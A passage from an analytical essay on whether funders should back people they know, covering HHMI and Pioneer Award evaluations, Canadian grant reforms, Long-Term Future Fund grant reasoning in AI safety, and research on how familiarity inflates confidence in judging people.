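Weighting can only adjust for differences that appear in the data. Ricón doubts that anyone could predict HHMI's picks from a table of publications and grants. They would at least want to read the scientists' papers, and perhaps meet them and visit their laboratories. The authors' model of the selection explained only 16 percent of the variation in who got an appointment, and Ricón suspects that much of the rest was not due to chance.

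Suppose two groups of scientists each publish an average of four highly cited papers in five years. HHMI appoints the first group because its judges recognize that those scientists are exceptionally good, while some members of the second have been lucky. Over the next five years, the first group again averages four such papers, but the second group averages only two because its luck doesn't last. Comparing the changes would make it look as if the appointment had doubled the first group's output, although that output stayed the same. Ricón makes the same point with investment funds, where the luckiest managers of the past five years look just like the best ones until their luck ends. He adds that the controls' output of top papers did decline after the appointments and that the paper does not explain why.

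The size of the effect also depends on the method. According to Ricón, the authors acknowledge that the method behind the 96 percent figure is more vulnerable to trends that began before the appointment. A more robust estimate is 43 percent. With that method, the evidence for newer topics is also weaker, because the difference in the age of keywords is no longer statistically significant. A 43 percent increase from changing how scientists are funded would still be impressive.

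Azoulay and colleagues conceded that they could not rule out that HHMI's judges had spotted people who were about to move in new directions before their papers showed it. They thought this unlikely, because the prizewinners had been just as original as the HHMI investigators beforehand and had been chosen by similar panels, sometimes with the same judges. They also pointed out that scientists could not nominate themselves, so adventurous people could not simply apply. Ricón replies that universities knew what HHMI liked and could have nominated such people.

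An early draft of the study also compared the HHMI scientists with 92 scientists who had MERIT awards, which NIH gave to especially promising work. MIT News reported in 2009 that the HHMI scientists had published three times as many papers in the top 1 percent as the prizewinners, but only 50 percent more than the MERIT scientists. In the top 5 percent, the HHMI and MERIT scientists were about even. These results fit both explanations. The gap may have been smaller because the MERIT scientists were closer to the HHMI scientists in ability, or because both groups had more time, since MERIT awards also provided longer support than ordinary NIH grants.

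Prestige is a less likely explanation. In a separate study, Azoulay and two colleagues examined papers that scientists had published before HHMI appointed them. If prestige drove citations, these papers should have been cited much more after the appointment. Citations rose only slightly and briefly. The rise was larger for papers whose quality was uncertain, which suggests that a funder's approval could influence opinion more in a field without agreed standards.

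Even if the appointment did cause the improvement, it changed several things at once. HHMI scientists got money on top of their other grants, long-term security and permission to change direction. They also attracted unusually good trainees. In the early draft, each HHMI scientist had trained an average of 1.13 later prizewinners, compared with 0.24 for the controls. Azoulay and colleagues thought that adventurous students and postdocs might be seeking out HHMI laboratories. If so, part of the measured benefit was a transfer, because a gifted postdoc who joins an HHMI laboratory instead of a control's raises the HHMI total and lowers the control total, even if science as a whole gains nothing.

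It is also unclear how long a funder should wait for results. Ricón discusses a mathematical model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues (2015) in which a funder gets the most breakthroughs by starting many projects and quickly ending those that show little promise. That would favor an approach quite unlike HHMI's. He objects that the model treats the supply of projects as fixed. Scientists who expect a funder to lose patience will not propose work that looks bad for six years and then succeeds.

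Azoulay told MIT News that the findings did not mean NIH should become HHMI, since science also needs people who refine earlier discoveries. He called the study "the first word on the topic, not the last".

### The Pioneer Awards and the price of a hit

NIH's own evaluation of its Pioneer Award, which Ricón describes in detail, came closer to comparing winners with people who nearly won. It compared 35 scientists who received the award between 2004 and 2006 with finalists, HHMI investigators, R01 grantees with similar records and R01 grantees picked at random. The evaluators also asked 94 experts to rate the importance and originality of 1,923 papers, so the results did not depend on citations alone.

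Overall, the Pioneers did about as well as the HHMI scientists and better than the finalists. The finalists did better than the matched R01 grantees, who in turn did better than the random ones. In the experts' ratings, about three quarters of the Pioneers' papers reached a level that only about a quarter of the matched grantees' papers did. But the finalists had slightly weaker citation records than the Pioneers to begin with, so the judges seem to have had some ability to tell winners from runners-up, which could explain part of the later gap between the two groups.

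A Pioneer Award also cost about twice as much as an average R01. For the same money, NIH could have funded randomly chosen R01 grants and gotten about twice as many papers, and most such portfolios would have had more total citations. Someone who thinks a few great papers matter more than all the rest could still reasonably prefer the Pioneers, whose best papers did better than those of the random portfolios. The evaluation did not report how many such papers each program produced per dollar, which a hits-based funder would most want to know.

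According to an earlier report on the program, about 80 percent of the unsuccessful applicants it covered had pursued their ideas at least in part, using other grants or working unfunded, and 24 percent had carried them out completely. A funder who picks excellent people may therefore pay for a good deal of work that would have happened anyway. Among 21 Pioneers, seven had moved to a different question and six considered their projects failures, so at least some used the freedom they got.

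### Canada's two kinds of grant

The Canadian agency's reform let researchers study who gains when reviewers mainly judge the applicant rather than the proposed research. For Project grants, reviewers based 75 percent of the score on ideas and methods and 25 percent on the team's expertise, experience and resources. In the first stage of the Foundation program, they based 75 percent on the applicant's leadership, productivity and the importance of past contributions, and 25 percent on a one-page summary of the planned research. Only applicants who passed this stage could submit a full proposal.

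Witteman, Hendricks and colleagues (2019) used this change as a natural experiment in *Are gender gaps due to evaluations of the applicant or the science?* Their earlier preprint, *Female grant applicants are equally successful when peer reviewers assess the science* (2018), gives the fullest account. They analyzed 23,918 applications from 7,093 scientists between 2011 and 2016, adjusting for age and field of research. Men's chance of success was 0.9 percentage points higher than women's in both the agency's older programs and Project grants. The gap was 4.0 points for Foundation grants.

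The Hospitalist reports that women had an 8.8 percent chance of winning a Foundation grant and men had a 12.7 percent chance, compared with 12.1 and 12.9 percent for a Project grant. The Foundation gap is large given that most applicants fail, and it appeared at the first stage, when reviewers were mainly judging the scientist.

Witteman and colleagues concluded that reviewers rated women less favorably as scientists and that women's research was not of lower quality, but they had no data on publications. If male applicants had published more, reviewers who gave most of the score to past achievements would have favored them even if they read every record fairly. The gap would then come from the criteria, although women might have published less because of earlier disadvantages. The agency also did not assign scientists to programs at random. Established scientists could apply for a Foundation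 grant only if their existing funding was due to end within certain dates, so they still had some choice of program, though a limited one.

In response, the agency asked reviewers to take training on unconscious bias and guaranteed that, if the training did not work, women would pass the first stage in proportion to their numbers. In the next round, men and women were equally successful. This shows that an agency can close such a gap while still judging scientists, but it is weak evidence for the training because the agency introduced both measures together.

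The agency later ended the Foundation program, partly because of concerns about how evenly it spread the money. Ricón thought this was a poor reason and complained that nobody seemed to have checked whether the grants produced better science. Witteman and colleagues advised funders to focus on the science rather than the scientist, but their Canadian study gives limited support for this advice because it measured who won grants and not what the winners discovered. If Foundation grants had the effect that HHMI's supporters claim, it might have been better to keep them and change how reviewers judged the applicants.

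### What carries over to people a funder knows

The HHMI and Canadian studies compare funding people with funding projects. In both, reviewers chose people mainly by their records, though HHMI also used some interviews. Neither study compares choosing people by acquaintance with choosing them by record, and the programs that relied most on acquaintance, Weaver's and Braben's, had no controls. The HHMI results therefore don't show whether funding friends works.

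Some of the evidence does apply here. If time and freedom helped HHMI's scientists, they should help other scientists of the same quality, however the funder found them. This supports the grants with few conditions that Karnofsky favored, equally for strangers and acquaintances. The program officer could offer the mathematician she has never met the same terms as her acquaintance.

If Ricón's selection objection is right, and HHMI's judges saw qualities that did not appear in the study's data, then the study is weaker evidence that freedom improves research but better evidence that skilled judges can recognize talent that simple measures miss. Defenders of personal trust believe both claims. They cannot count the whole 96 percent toward each, though, because any part due to the judges' skill was not due to the grant.

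Such skill would not have to come from knowing the candidates either. The judges could have learned a lot by reading the papers closely, as any competent stranger could. They were also working in an established science and choosing among people who had already run their own laboratories and published important results. By contrast, a funder of alignment research may have to judge a 24-year-old with two unpublished drafts that experts disagree about. Citations would not settle the disagreement later, because a popular school of thought can collect plenty of them while working on the wrong problem.

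The Canadian results are a reason for caution whenever a funder judges people, but they do not show whether knowing the applicants would widen or narrow the gap between men and women. An officer who has worked with a woman for six years has detailed evidence about her and less need to rely on assumptions about women in general. But the officer has such evidence only about people he or she has had the chance to know, and if most of them are men, women the officer does not know may do even worse than women did in Canada.

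## How AI safety funders have relied on people they know

Warren Weaver's officers kept their opinions of scientists in private files, but the managers of the Long-Term Future Fund published many of theirs. In its April 2019 round, the fund awarded $875,150 to 21 people and organizations, an average of about $42,000 each. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) gives reasons for every grant, usually written by the manager who most favored it. Oliver Habryka, who wrote most of the explanations, tried to give the arguments that had driven his decisions, even when he could think of others that were easier to defend in public. Few funders have disclosed so much of their thinking, and some readers attacked it.

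### What the managers had to go on

Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers. One planned to study how ecosystems survive mutations and apply the lessons to AI. Another wanted to prove what a given AI system can and cannot represent internally, and the third was looking for the basic elements of abstract concepts. Zhu justified each recommendation by saying that the research direction was promising and that Zhu learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with the applicant.

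Learning from someone is evidence of their competence, since people can rarely teach an informed listener much about a subject they don't understand. But in a field without agreed standards, a listener can also be impressed by an idea that is new and wrong. Zhu gave no examples of things learned in the conversations, so donors could not judge for themselves.

Zhu knew two of the three applicants only from conversation, but had founded a software company with the third, who managed six engineers there for two years. Few referees have seen how an applicant behaves when things go wrong, as a former business partner has. But running an engineering team takes different skills from choosing a research problem.

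Zhu expected researchers at MIRI to assess the work of all three. These researchers were better placed than most people to follow it. But a MIRI researcher had recommended one of the three for funding, and MIRI received $50,000 in the same round, so MIRI's researchers probably shared many of Zhu's opinions about which research was promising.

Matt Wage relied more on endorsements from others. He recommended $40,000 for role-playing exercises about AI strategy because he liked the applicant's earlier work and several people the managers trusted had endorsed it. For a $50,000 grant toward research on the psychology of effective altruism, he mentioned only the applicant's position at Harvard and the good opinion of one trusted academic.

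Habryka recommended a grant despite his own doubts because people whose judgment he trusted were excited about it. A doctoral student wanted $30,000 to work on impact measures, which are meant to stop an AI agent from changing its surroundings more than its task requires. Habryka thought this was very unlikely to help much with the central problems of alignment, and a variety of researchers he had talked to agreed. But he had not spent enough time on the subject to put much weight on his own view, and he thought he would not have recommended the grant without the enthusiasts. He did not explain why they should count for more than the skeptics, though a hits-based funder may welcome an idea that divides experts.

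Habryka could judge how the student worked. The student had reviewed math textbooks on the forum LessWrong, asked for criticism early and soon produced original ideas. The grant therefore relied both on vouching for the research direction and on a track record that anyone could inspect.

Habryka had much less evidence to support a $20,000 grant to a researcher who lived in his group house. He said he hesitated because the grant rested mainly on his recommendation, he had a conflict of interest, and he had not seen "concrete, externally verifiable evidence" that clearly demonstrated the housemate's judgment and competence. He relied instead on his own impression, the impressions of others, and a strong recommendation from a collaborator whose thinking he admired. Disclosing this let donors discount his opinion, but a manager with a conflict of interest was still the grant's main advocate.

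Habryka trusted MIRI's values enough to rely on decisions he could not follow. Its core staff had worked on alignment when almost every incentive favored other work. He took this as a strong sign of integrity and a reason to expect that when MIRI did something strange, it would often be right even if he could not see why. That is a large inference, because people can make sacrifices for a cause and still choose the wrong research. He added that many people and organizations he trusted had supported MIRI, including Open Philanthropy, whose grants to MIRI were contested. Several of these supporters belonged to the same circles, so their agreement was weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent supporters.

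Funders who knew an organization well could also learn about its problems. The round's largest grant, $150,000, went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which ran workshops on reasoning. Habryka worked in the same building as CFAR and was technically its employee, because it provided operational support to LessWrong, where he worked. He still published a long list of doubts. All of CFAR's founding staff had left, it was struggling to attract talented people, and the remaining staff seemed uninterested in expanding the introductory workshops he valued most. He learned some of this in recent conversations with CFAR, and a donor without such contact would have struggled to find it out. He recommended the grant anyway, partly because CFAR might otherwise have had to lay people off before he could reach a firmer view.

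### Grants to strangers

The managers also funded people who were not their friends. Habryka told readers that he had never dealt directly with the people behind about six of the 14 grants he had written up. He recommended $70,000 for Metaculus, a forecasting website, though he barely knew its founder. He judged a community center in Moscow, which received $50,000, largely on its organizers' account of their work.

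Metaculus and the Moscow center both had track records, and Habryka did not require a comparable one from his housemate. Metaculus had about 10,000 registered users, who had made more than 120,000 predictions. The Moscow center had been largely self-sufficient for four years and drew about 100 people a week to its events. Habryka still gave Metaculus less than half of the $150,000 it wanted, because nobody was running it full time. He also wanted to talk more with the Moscow group before making similar grants.

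Strangers without much of a record could get money if little could go wrong. The smallest grant, $10,000, paid for someone to study AI safety before starting a doctorate. Habryka did not know this person well and had not had time to look closely at the references, but the fund had already paid for a successful event the applicant ran. He also recommended $28,000 to give copies of a novel about scientific thinking to math olympiad students, although he didn't know the applicant and had no strong endorsement. The Centre for Effective Altruism had to approve the fund's grants, and a private donor paid for the books before it decided.

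Habryka said the managers had turned down some seemingly good plans because they would have needed a great deal of time to assess the applicants. He thought this was probably why the grants leaned toward people the managers had dealt with before. Indirect connections also mattered a lot, since someone on the team usually knew a person who knew the applicant.

AI safety funders continued to rely on people they knew after 2019. When the Long-Term Future Fund (2020) took questions from the public, the manager Asya Bergal said one common reason she rejected applications was that the project needed exceptional execution, but the applicant had no track record in the area and nobody whose judgment she trusted could vouch for them. Two equally able applicants with the same plan could therefore get different answers because Bergal knew one applicant's referee and not the other's.

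She was more open to people who wanted to move into AI safety from another technical field. AI safety had no standards of its own, but she could judge their earlier work by the standards of the field they came from. She also considered their references, talked to them, and looked at whether their proposal showed that they understood the new subject. She thought such grants were a good use of money because a successful one might lead to a whole career of safety research.

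### The years an outsider needs

Habryka recommended $30,000 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy after reading only a little of the applicant's work. He found what he read promising but said it was not why he made the grant. The applicant had belonged for several years to the network of people working on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or future) and had recently left a job at a research group. Habryka wanted her to have time to find another good position.

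He adapted the argument from advice that the startup investor Y Combinator gives to companies. He thought that moving someone who had already shown skill and trustworthiness was easier than finding somebody new. An outsider with similar skills would need a few years to understand the community and show that they could be trusted.

A delay of that length would greatly reduce what an outsider could contribute. If an outsider with ten working years ahead spends the first three settling in and achieves nothing in that time, the field gets seven useful years. To match an insider who is productive for all ten, the outsider would have to do work worth 43 percent more each year. With a one-year delay, 11 percent more would be enough. For a funder who expects dangerous AI within five years, a three-year delay would leave only two useful years, and the outsider's work would have to be worth two and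 a half times as much each year. Funders who think time is short therefore have an extra reason to prefer insiders.

Some of the delay comes from the time a newcomer needs to learn which problems matter, what others have tried and who is working on what. This takes longer than reading the literature, because people in the field share many of their ideas only in conversation. But it need not take years. The student who worked on impact measures made what Habryka called novel contributions "quite quickly", while learning the subject in public.

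How long a newcomer needs to win trust depends much more on the people whose trust they need. Habryka estimated that vetting an unfamiliar applicant properly would take a manager at least five more hours, and often ten. If a manager's time is worth $100 an hour, that is $500 to $1,000, or about 2 to 3 percent of a $30,000 grant. He estimated that the whole round of about 100 applications would have needed 250 to 500 extra hours. At the same rate, even 500 hours would have cost $50,000, less than 6 percent of what the fund gave away.

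The managers were unpaid volunteers with other jobs, so they could not simply work the extra hours needed to vet outsiders. But relying on volunteers was a choice, and donors could have paid for more vetting. To the extent that outsiders waited for years because nobody had ten hours to check them, the network caused the shortage of time that counted against them.

Ten hours would not be enough to learn everything about a person. A manager can learn much about someone's competence from past work, but has few chances to observe their honesty in an interview. This is the best argument for Habryka's few years of acquaintance. It applies more to someone who will run an organization than to someone receiving six months of research funding, and people who had known Sam Bankman-Fried for a long time still vouched for him.

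Part of the argument was a comparison between the applicant and an outsider with similar skills, but Habryka had not looked closely at the applicant's skills. A research group had hired her, which was some evidence of them. He promised to read much more of her research if she applied again, so he was treating the grant partly as a trial. An outsider with the same unread research would have struggled to get that trial.

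### What became of the grants

By 2020, Jonas Vollmer was running EA Funds, the parent of the Long-Term Future Fund. Answering questions put to the fund that year, he said he thought some of its April 2019 grants had not been good and some of the public criticism had been right. He declined to name the grants, to avoid harming the recipients. He also recalled one conflict of interest that the fund might have handled badly, but thought that other conflicts donors suspected either did not exist or had been handled properly. One reader who had found many of the 2019 grants suspicious now thought quite a few of them had turned out well. Habryka worried that pressure to make safer grants had since greatly reduced the fund's expected value.

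In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), the researcher Nuño Sempere tried to find out how the grants from April 2019 and the previous round had turned out. He searched for each grantee on Google, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, and judged each grant against its own aims.

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
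| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations and six fell short. The other six, which received more than a third of the money, left too little public evidence to judge. The success rate was therefore between 48 and 74 percent, depending on how many of those six succeeded. Sempere also excluded five grants, worth $195,000, because of conflicts of interest. Including them as unknowns widens the range to between 39 and 79 percent.

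These are respectable results for speculative grants to individuals, but they provide little evidence about trust. Sempere did not publish separate results for people the managers knew and people they did not, and there would have been too few grants to compare anyway. Suppose 10 of the 17 grants with clear results had gone to acquaintances, and 8 of those (80 percent) had succeeded, compared with 3 of the 7 (43 percent) to strangers. If acquaintance made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in favor of acquaintances about 14 percent of the time.

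Sempere also had no information about rejected applicants, so the managers may have picked well from the people they knew and still passed over better strangers. The grades also depend on expectations, so a grant to a stranger could exceed low expectations yet achieve less than a grant to an acquaintance that fell short of high ones. Sempere thought the results might reflect the right amount of risk for hits-based giving, but his categories could not show whether any grant was a hit.

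The missing grants are unlikely to be a random sample. Sempere skipped grantees who had told him things in confidence without expecting him to evaluate them, so the omissions probably include some well-connected ones. The idea for the review had come from someone who received $70,000 in the April round for a forecasting platform. Leaving out these grants was the honest choice, but in a network this small it removed evidence about the relationships in dispute.

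Sempere's most useful finding was that applicants with experience of the work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. Robert Miles, for example, was already making popular videos about AI safety when he received $39,000 to make more. Average views of his new videos rose from about 20,000 to 107,000 over the next two years, though Sempere noted that nobody knew how many viewers had gone on to do anything about AI safety.

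This finding favors track records over impressions, but it does not completely separate the two, because people who have done a kind of work before have also had more chances to meet the managers. Sempere thought the finding suggested a system in which people start a project for free, prove they can do it and get paid later. Such a system gives funders better evidence, but it shuts out people who can't afford to work without pay.

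### Funders, researchers and their friends

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a December 2025 article in Transformer, described how many of these relationships remained. The article disclosed that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's primary funder. This gives Transformer a reason to be lenient with the network, although the article was quite critical.

One example in the article was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Its founder and several of its researchers had come from leading AI companies, and it had hired former employees of Coefficient and Longview Philanthropy. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded. Christiano was by then head of safety at a US government center for AI standards, and he was married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient.

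Alex Altair, who had recently chosen people for the research group Dovetail, told the magazine that he could just message someone he already knew. When a stranger applied, his reaction was, "Well, now I have to vet you." He was describing the same shortage of time that shaped the April 2019 grants, not necessarily a dislike of strangers.

Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled conflicts between companies and safety researchers in good faith. The article mainly warned that people who live and work together can mistake a shared opinion for a fact and steer money toward a few fashionable ideas. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal workings, "misguided". He attributed it to the attitudes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers.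 The article didn't report how much money followed personal ties or how the funded work turned out, so it shows that the danger is plausible but not how large it is.

It also described a way in for people whom grantmakers have never met. Applications to the MATS training program had risen about twentyfold in three years. Such a program can assess thousands of these people and introduce the best of them to researchers. The people who select its fellows then have much of the power that an individual funder's acquaintances once had.

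### Coefficient Giving's search for founders

By 2026 funders had far more money to give away. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a table of the field's main funders, Coefficient Giving made 226 AI safety grants worth $400 million in 2025 and expected to give $1 billion in 2026. It had 70 people working on AI safety. If that number stayed the same, it would give about $14 million per staff member in 2026, up from less than $6 million. Coefficient called its teams for global catastrophic risks "acutely capacity-constrained" and set out to hire at least ten more people.

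*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026, described how Coefficient's AI teams found projects. They considered submitted proposals and renewed and expanded earlier grants. Increasingly, they also created new grantees by identifying a gap in the field, recruiting someone to start an organization to fill it, and helping that person begin quickly. Coefficient had closed an open call for proposals to free up staff for this. Another of its posts, *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*, advertised for recruiters to help with the search.

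Choosing a founder depends more on judging people than most grants do, because the organization does not exist yet and has no track record. A closed call for proposals gives strangers one less way to get noticed. But a full-time recruiter may look well beyond a program officer's friends, and an officer who starts with a gap to fill may find someone who would never have applied. Coefficient Giving also ran an open call for founders, Project Tailwind. Coefficient Giving has not published how many founders its staff already knew, so outsiders can't tell whether the search has widened the staff's network or relied more heavily on it.

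Coefficient told potential recruits that they would benefit from "special funder access to private information about grantees and grantee impacts". It had made hundreds of AI grants since 2015 and could see the results. This is an advantage over the Long-Term Future Fund's volunteers in 2019, because a funder that sees results can correct its impressions of people. A grantee may also tell a funder about a failed experiment or a departing manager that it wouldn't announce publicly. But grantees who want a renewal have a reason to hide such things, and the funder learns much more about people who already have grants than about people who don't.

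The writer Scott Alexander, who had sometimes helped choose grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, doubted that grantmakers were that scarce. The post had warned that for every grantmaker Coefficient failed to hire, millions of dollars would usually go unspent for another year. Alexander named five organizations, including MATS and METR, that he thought could use an extra $10 million well. He pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund hired people for a month or two and relied on their common sense to give millions of dollars to groups like these. He argued that if this approach worked, Coefficient should be able to use it too, and that if choosing well was too hard for it to work, the fund was doing harm and ought to stop.

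A team leader at Coefficient replied that a good organization might still have a funding gap for several reasons. It might want other funders so that it did not depend on Coefficient, or it might have good uses for more money that fell below Coefficient's standard. Some organizations had only recently become able to spend more, and others were waiting for staff to review them. Most of the new employees' time would in any case go into strategy and finding founders, which took much longer than answering applications.

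Coefficient's reply is a fairly good answer to Alexander's dilemma. Both funders can be right if the easy grants are worth making but cannot absorb most of the money. Even at $10 million each, Alexander's five organizations would take $50 million, or 5 percent of Coefficient's expected AI giving for the year. Coefficient said that a single new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year. But it also conceded part of Alexander's point, since some organizations it knew and liked were waiting only because nobody had time to review them. Applicants it did not know had to get the attention of the same overworked staff without the advantage of an existing relationship.

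The team leader added that private information made him pessimistic about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees, and he wondered whether its grantmakers would have chosen differently if they had known more. He may well have been right, but neither Alexander nor the grantees could check. Another reader suggested that Coefficient tell the fund which of its explanations applied to each applicant. The fund's grantmakers could then use the information, but one funder's mistaken impression of a person could also spread to the other.

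## When familiarity is mistaken for competence

The Coefficient team leader who was pessimistic about some of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grantees may have known important things about them. He may also have been more confident than his information justified, and he could not easily have told whether he was. Much of the psychological case against personal trust is based on this problem. As a funder spends more time with a researcher, she becomes more confident in her opinion of him and often comes to like him more, but her opinion of his research ability may not become any more accurate.

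This objection can apply even if acquaintance is informative. A funder may learn a good deal about someone in six years and still overestimate how much she has learned. In the earlier model, this overconfidence led a funder to support far too many of the people she knew.

### How confidence outgrows accuracy

Swann and Gill (1997), in *Confidence and Accuracy in Person Perception*, tested how well dating couples in Texas knew each other. The couples had been together for three weeks to six years. One partner answered questionnaires about sexual history, self-esteem, abilities and favorite activities. The other predicted the answers and estimated how likely the predictions were to be right.

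The predictors were about 80 percent confident on average. On the 37 questions about activities, they thought they had exactly matched their partner's answer about 22 times but had done so only about 11 times. Guessing would have produced about 5 matches, so they knew something about their partners, but much less than they believed.

People who were more involved in the relationship were more confident on all four questionnaires, and people who had been together longer were more confident about sexual history. Neither group was significantly better at predicting the pattern of a partner's answers. When Swann and Gill compared partners across couples instead, the more involved people did better only on the questionnaire about activities. Confidence was a poor guide to who had predicted the pattern well, except on self-esteem.

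Long relationships may contain mostly confident people because couples who feel they barely know each other break up early. To avoid this problem, Swann and Gill followed 40 college roommates who had not known each other before the semester. Over six weeks, the roommates' average confidence rose from 63 to 70 percent. The average correlation between predicted and actual answers rose from about 0.42 to 0.47, which could be due to chance (p = 0.12). With only 40 people, the study could easily have missed a modest improvement, and six weeks is much shorter than the program officer's six years. The study is better evidence that confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy than that people learn nothing from living together.

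Swann and Gill attributed the gap to the richness of people's impressions. In a third study, they gave 55 people five minutes to describe a dating partner's personality. Independent judges rated how much information each description contained and how well the writer had connected it. People in longer and more involved relationships had richer impressions, and people with richer impressions were more confident. But a detail can enrich an impression without being relevant to the question. Someone who learns that a partner gives to charity and goes to church may feel surer that the partner has had few lovers, because all three seem to be signs of a moral person.

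After six years, the program officer probably knows her acquaintance's sense of humor, how he treats students and when he expects dangerous AI to arrive. These details make him vivid to her, but few of them bear on whether he chooses good research problems. The two projects he dropped when the results turned bad are much more relevant. If she remembered only those, she would feel that she knew him less well but would have lost little evidence about his judgment.

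People do have some sense of when they are right. Medical Xpress (2011) described research on first impressions, led by the psychologist Jeremy Biesanz, in which moderately confident people were the most accurate and highly confident people did no better. Part of their accuracy came from assuming that a new acquaintance was like most people, for example in preferring to be friendly rather than quarrelsome. That assumption is usually right, but it does little to help a funder find the few researchers who are unlike the rest.

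People can come to like something more without learning anything new about it. The psychologist Robert Zajonc showed in 1968 that people rated unfamiliar words, characters and faces more favorably the more often they had seen them, and he called this the mere exposure effect. In a later classroom experiment, Richard Moreland and Scott Beach had four women attend a course 0, 5, 10 or 15 times without talking to the other students. At the end of the term, the students rated the women who had attended more often as more attractive. A researcher who works in the same building as a funder gets this advantage without earning it.

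Liking can then affect the funder's opinion of the research through the halo effect, in which a general impression of someone influences judgments of their separate qualities. Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after noticing that army officers who rated a man highly on one quality tended to rate him highly on others, even when the qualities had little to do with each other. The effect probably has less influence on a mathematician judging a friend's proof, because the mathematician can check the steps. When reviewers disagree about whether an idea is important or confused, the funder has more room to be generous without noticing.

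### Interviews with random answers

Many funders meet an applicant only once or twice. Warren Weaver preferred these meetings to be informal. Psychologists call such a meeting an unstructured interview, because the interviewer asks each candidate whatever seems useful at the time.

In *Belief in the unstructured interview*, Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2013) asked 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University to predict another student's grades for a semester. Each participant interviewed the student for 20 minutes and then saw the student's earlier grades, which the experimenters described as the best statistical predictor. Most participants also predicted the grades of a second student they did not interview.

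Predictions made after an interview correlated at 0.31 with actual grades, compared with 0.61 for predictions made without one. Participants could have reached 0.65 by predicting that each student would repeat their earlier average. Dana and colleagues attributed the weaker predictions after interviews to dilution, in which people rely less on good evidence when they also have irrelevant details.

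In some of the interviews, participants could ask only questions with two possible answers, and halfway through, the interviewee secretly began choosing answers by a rule based on the first letters of the question's last two words. The interviewees worried that participants would catch on, but the interviews proceeded normally. Participants rated how much they could infer about the person on a four-point scale. The average was 2.85 for those who got random answers, 2.72 for those who got honest answers to the same kind of question, and 2.80 for those who could ask anything. The differences were not significant, so participants who got random answers felt they had learned about as much as the others did.

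The evidence that interviews do harm is weaker than the evidence that people find meaning in random answers. The first experiment used only seven sets of grades. In the second, 64 students watched recorded interviews with eight new interviewees, and their predictions were about equally poor with an interview (0.28) and without one (0.26). But of the 32 who saw a completely random interview, 19 guessed that the answers were real, even after learning that half the recordings were random. When Dana and colleagues described the setup to another 169 students, 57 percent thought a random interview would help them more than no interview.

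Professionals have made similar mistakes. In 1979 the state legislature forced the University of Texas Medical School at Houston to admit 50 more students late in the admissions season. The school took them from applicants it had rejected largely because of unstructured interviews. By the end of their first year after medical school, these students had done about as well in coursework and clinical work as those the school had preferred. The interviews had apparently added little to what the school already knew from the applications.

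A funder of alignment research seldom has evidence as good as a student's earlier grades, so she has less reason than the students did to worry that an interview will dilute better evidence. But she is just as able to turn an applicant's answers into a convincing story, and with no end-of-semester grades to check it against, she may never find out that it was wrong.

### What acquaintances judge well

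Other research is much more favorable to judgments based on acquaintance. *An Other Perspective on Personality* (Connelly and Ones, 2010) combined 263 samples in which people had rated the personalities of more than 44,000 others. These ratings predicted job performance and academic achievement substantially better than self-ratings did. Raters were somewhat more accurate if they saw the person often, but much more accurate only if they also knew the person intimately.

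Connelly and Ones also calculated how well two people who know someone in the same way agree about that person. The correlations below adjust for how a rater's answers vary from day to day.

| Trait | Two friends | Two work colleagues | Two strangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Openness to experience | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
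| Emotional stability | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.33 |

Friends agreed more than strangers on every trait, and the difference was largest for emotional stability, which is hard to see from outside. But two friends may agree because they have heard the same stories, so their agreement doesn't prove they are right. Agreeableness, which covers qualities such as kindness and cooperativeness, is a particular problem because Connelly and Ones suspect that raters partly report how much they like the person. When a funder calls a researcher generous or easy to work with, she may partly be describing her affection for him.

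People can judge how well someone will do at work without having worked with them. *A narrower scope or a clearer lens for personality?* compares 97 people's ratings of themselves with ratings of them by 291 others. Even ratings by acquaintances who knew a person only outside work predicted job performance better than the person's own ratings did. Karnofsky's and Habryka's housemates could therefore have provided real evidence about how people work.

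The psychologist Simine Vazire found in 2010 that friends can also judge intellect. She asked 165 people to rate themselves, collected ratings of them from friends and strangers, and then gave them a series of tests. People were the best judges of their own anxiety, but their friends best judged traits such as intelligence and creativity. This supports a funder who thinks years of conversation have taught her how clever someone is.

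These results are compatible with Swann and Gill's, because a friend can be more accurate than a stranger and still be far too confident. Most of the studies also compare friends' judgments with people's opinions of themselves, which is a fairly low standard. In the first Carnegie Mellon experiment, a student's previous grades were a better guide than an interviewer's impression, and a friend's judgment might do no better against a good track record.

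The larger difficulty for a funder is that none of these traits is the same as being good at choosing which research directions to spend years on. She can see that a researcher is diligent if he finishes what he starts and answers criticism carefully, and she can see how quickly he understands a new argument. But however well she knows him, she can't tell whether his approach to supervising AI will still work on systems more capable than today's.

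A researcher's diligence cannot make up for many poor choices of direction. Suppose one researcher gets 50 percent more done than another, but only 10 percent of his projects are in a direction that turns out to matter, compared with 20 percent of the other's. If an average year in a useful direction is worth 1, the diligent researcher's expected value per year is 0.15 (1.5 × 0.10) and the other's is 0.20. A funder who knows both well may prefer the first, because she sees his diligence every week and may wait a decade to learn whether his projects mattered.

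For some grants, the funder already knows that the direction is useful. If she wants someone to run a training program or repeat an experiment, she mostly needs a competent and reliable person, and knowing the applicants gives her good evidence of that. Defenders of personal trust make their boldest claim about grants that let a researcher choose the problem, but the personality research supports that claim least.

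### When an intuition deserves trust

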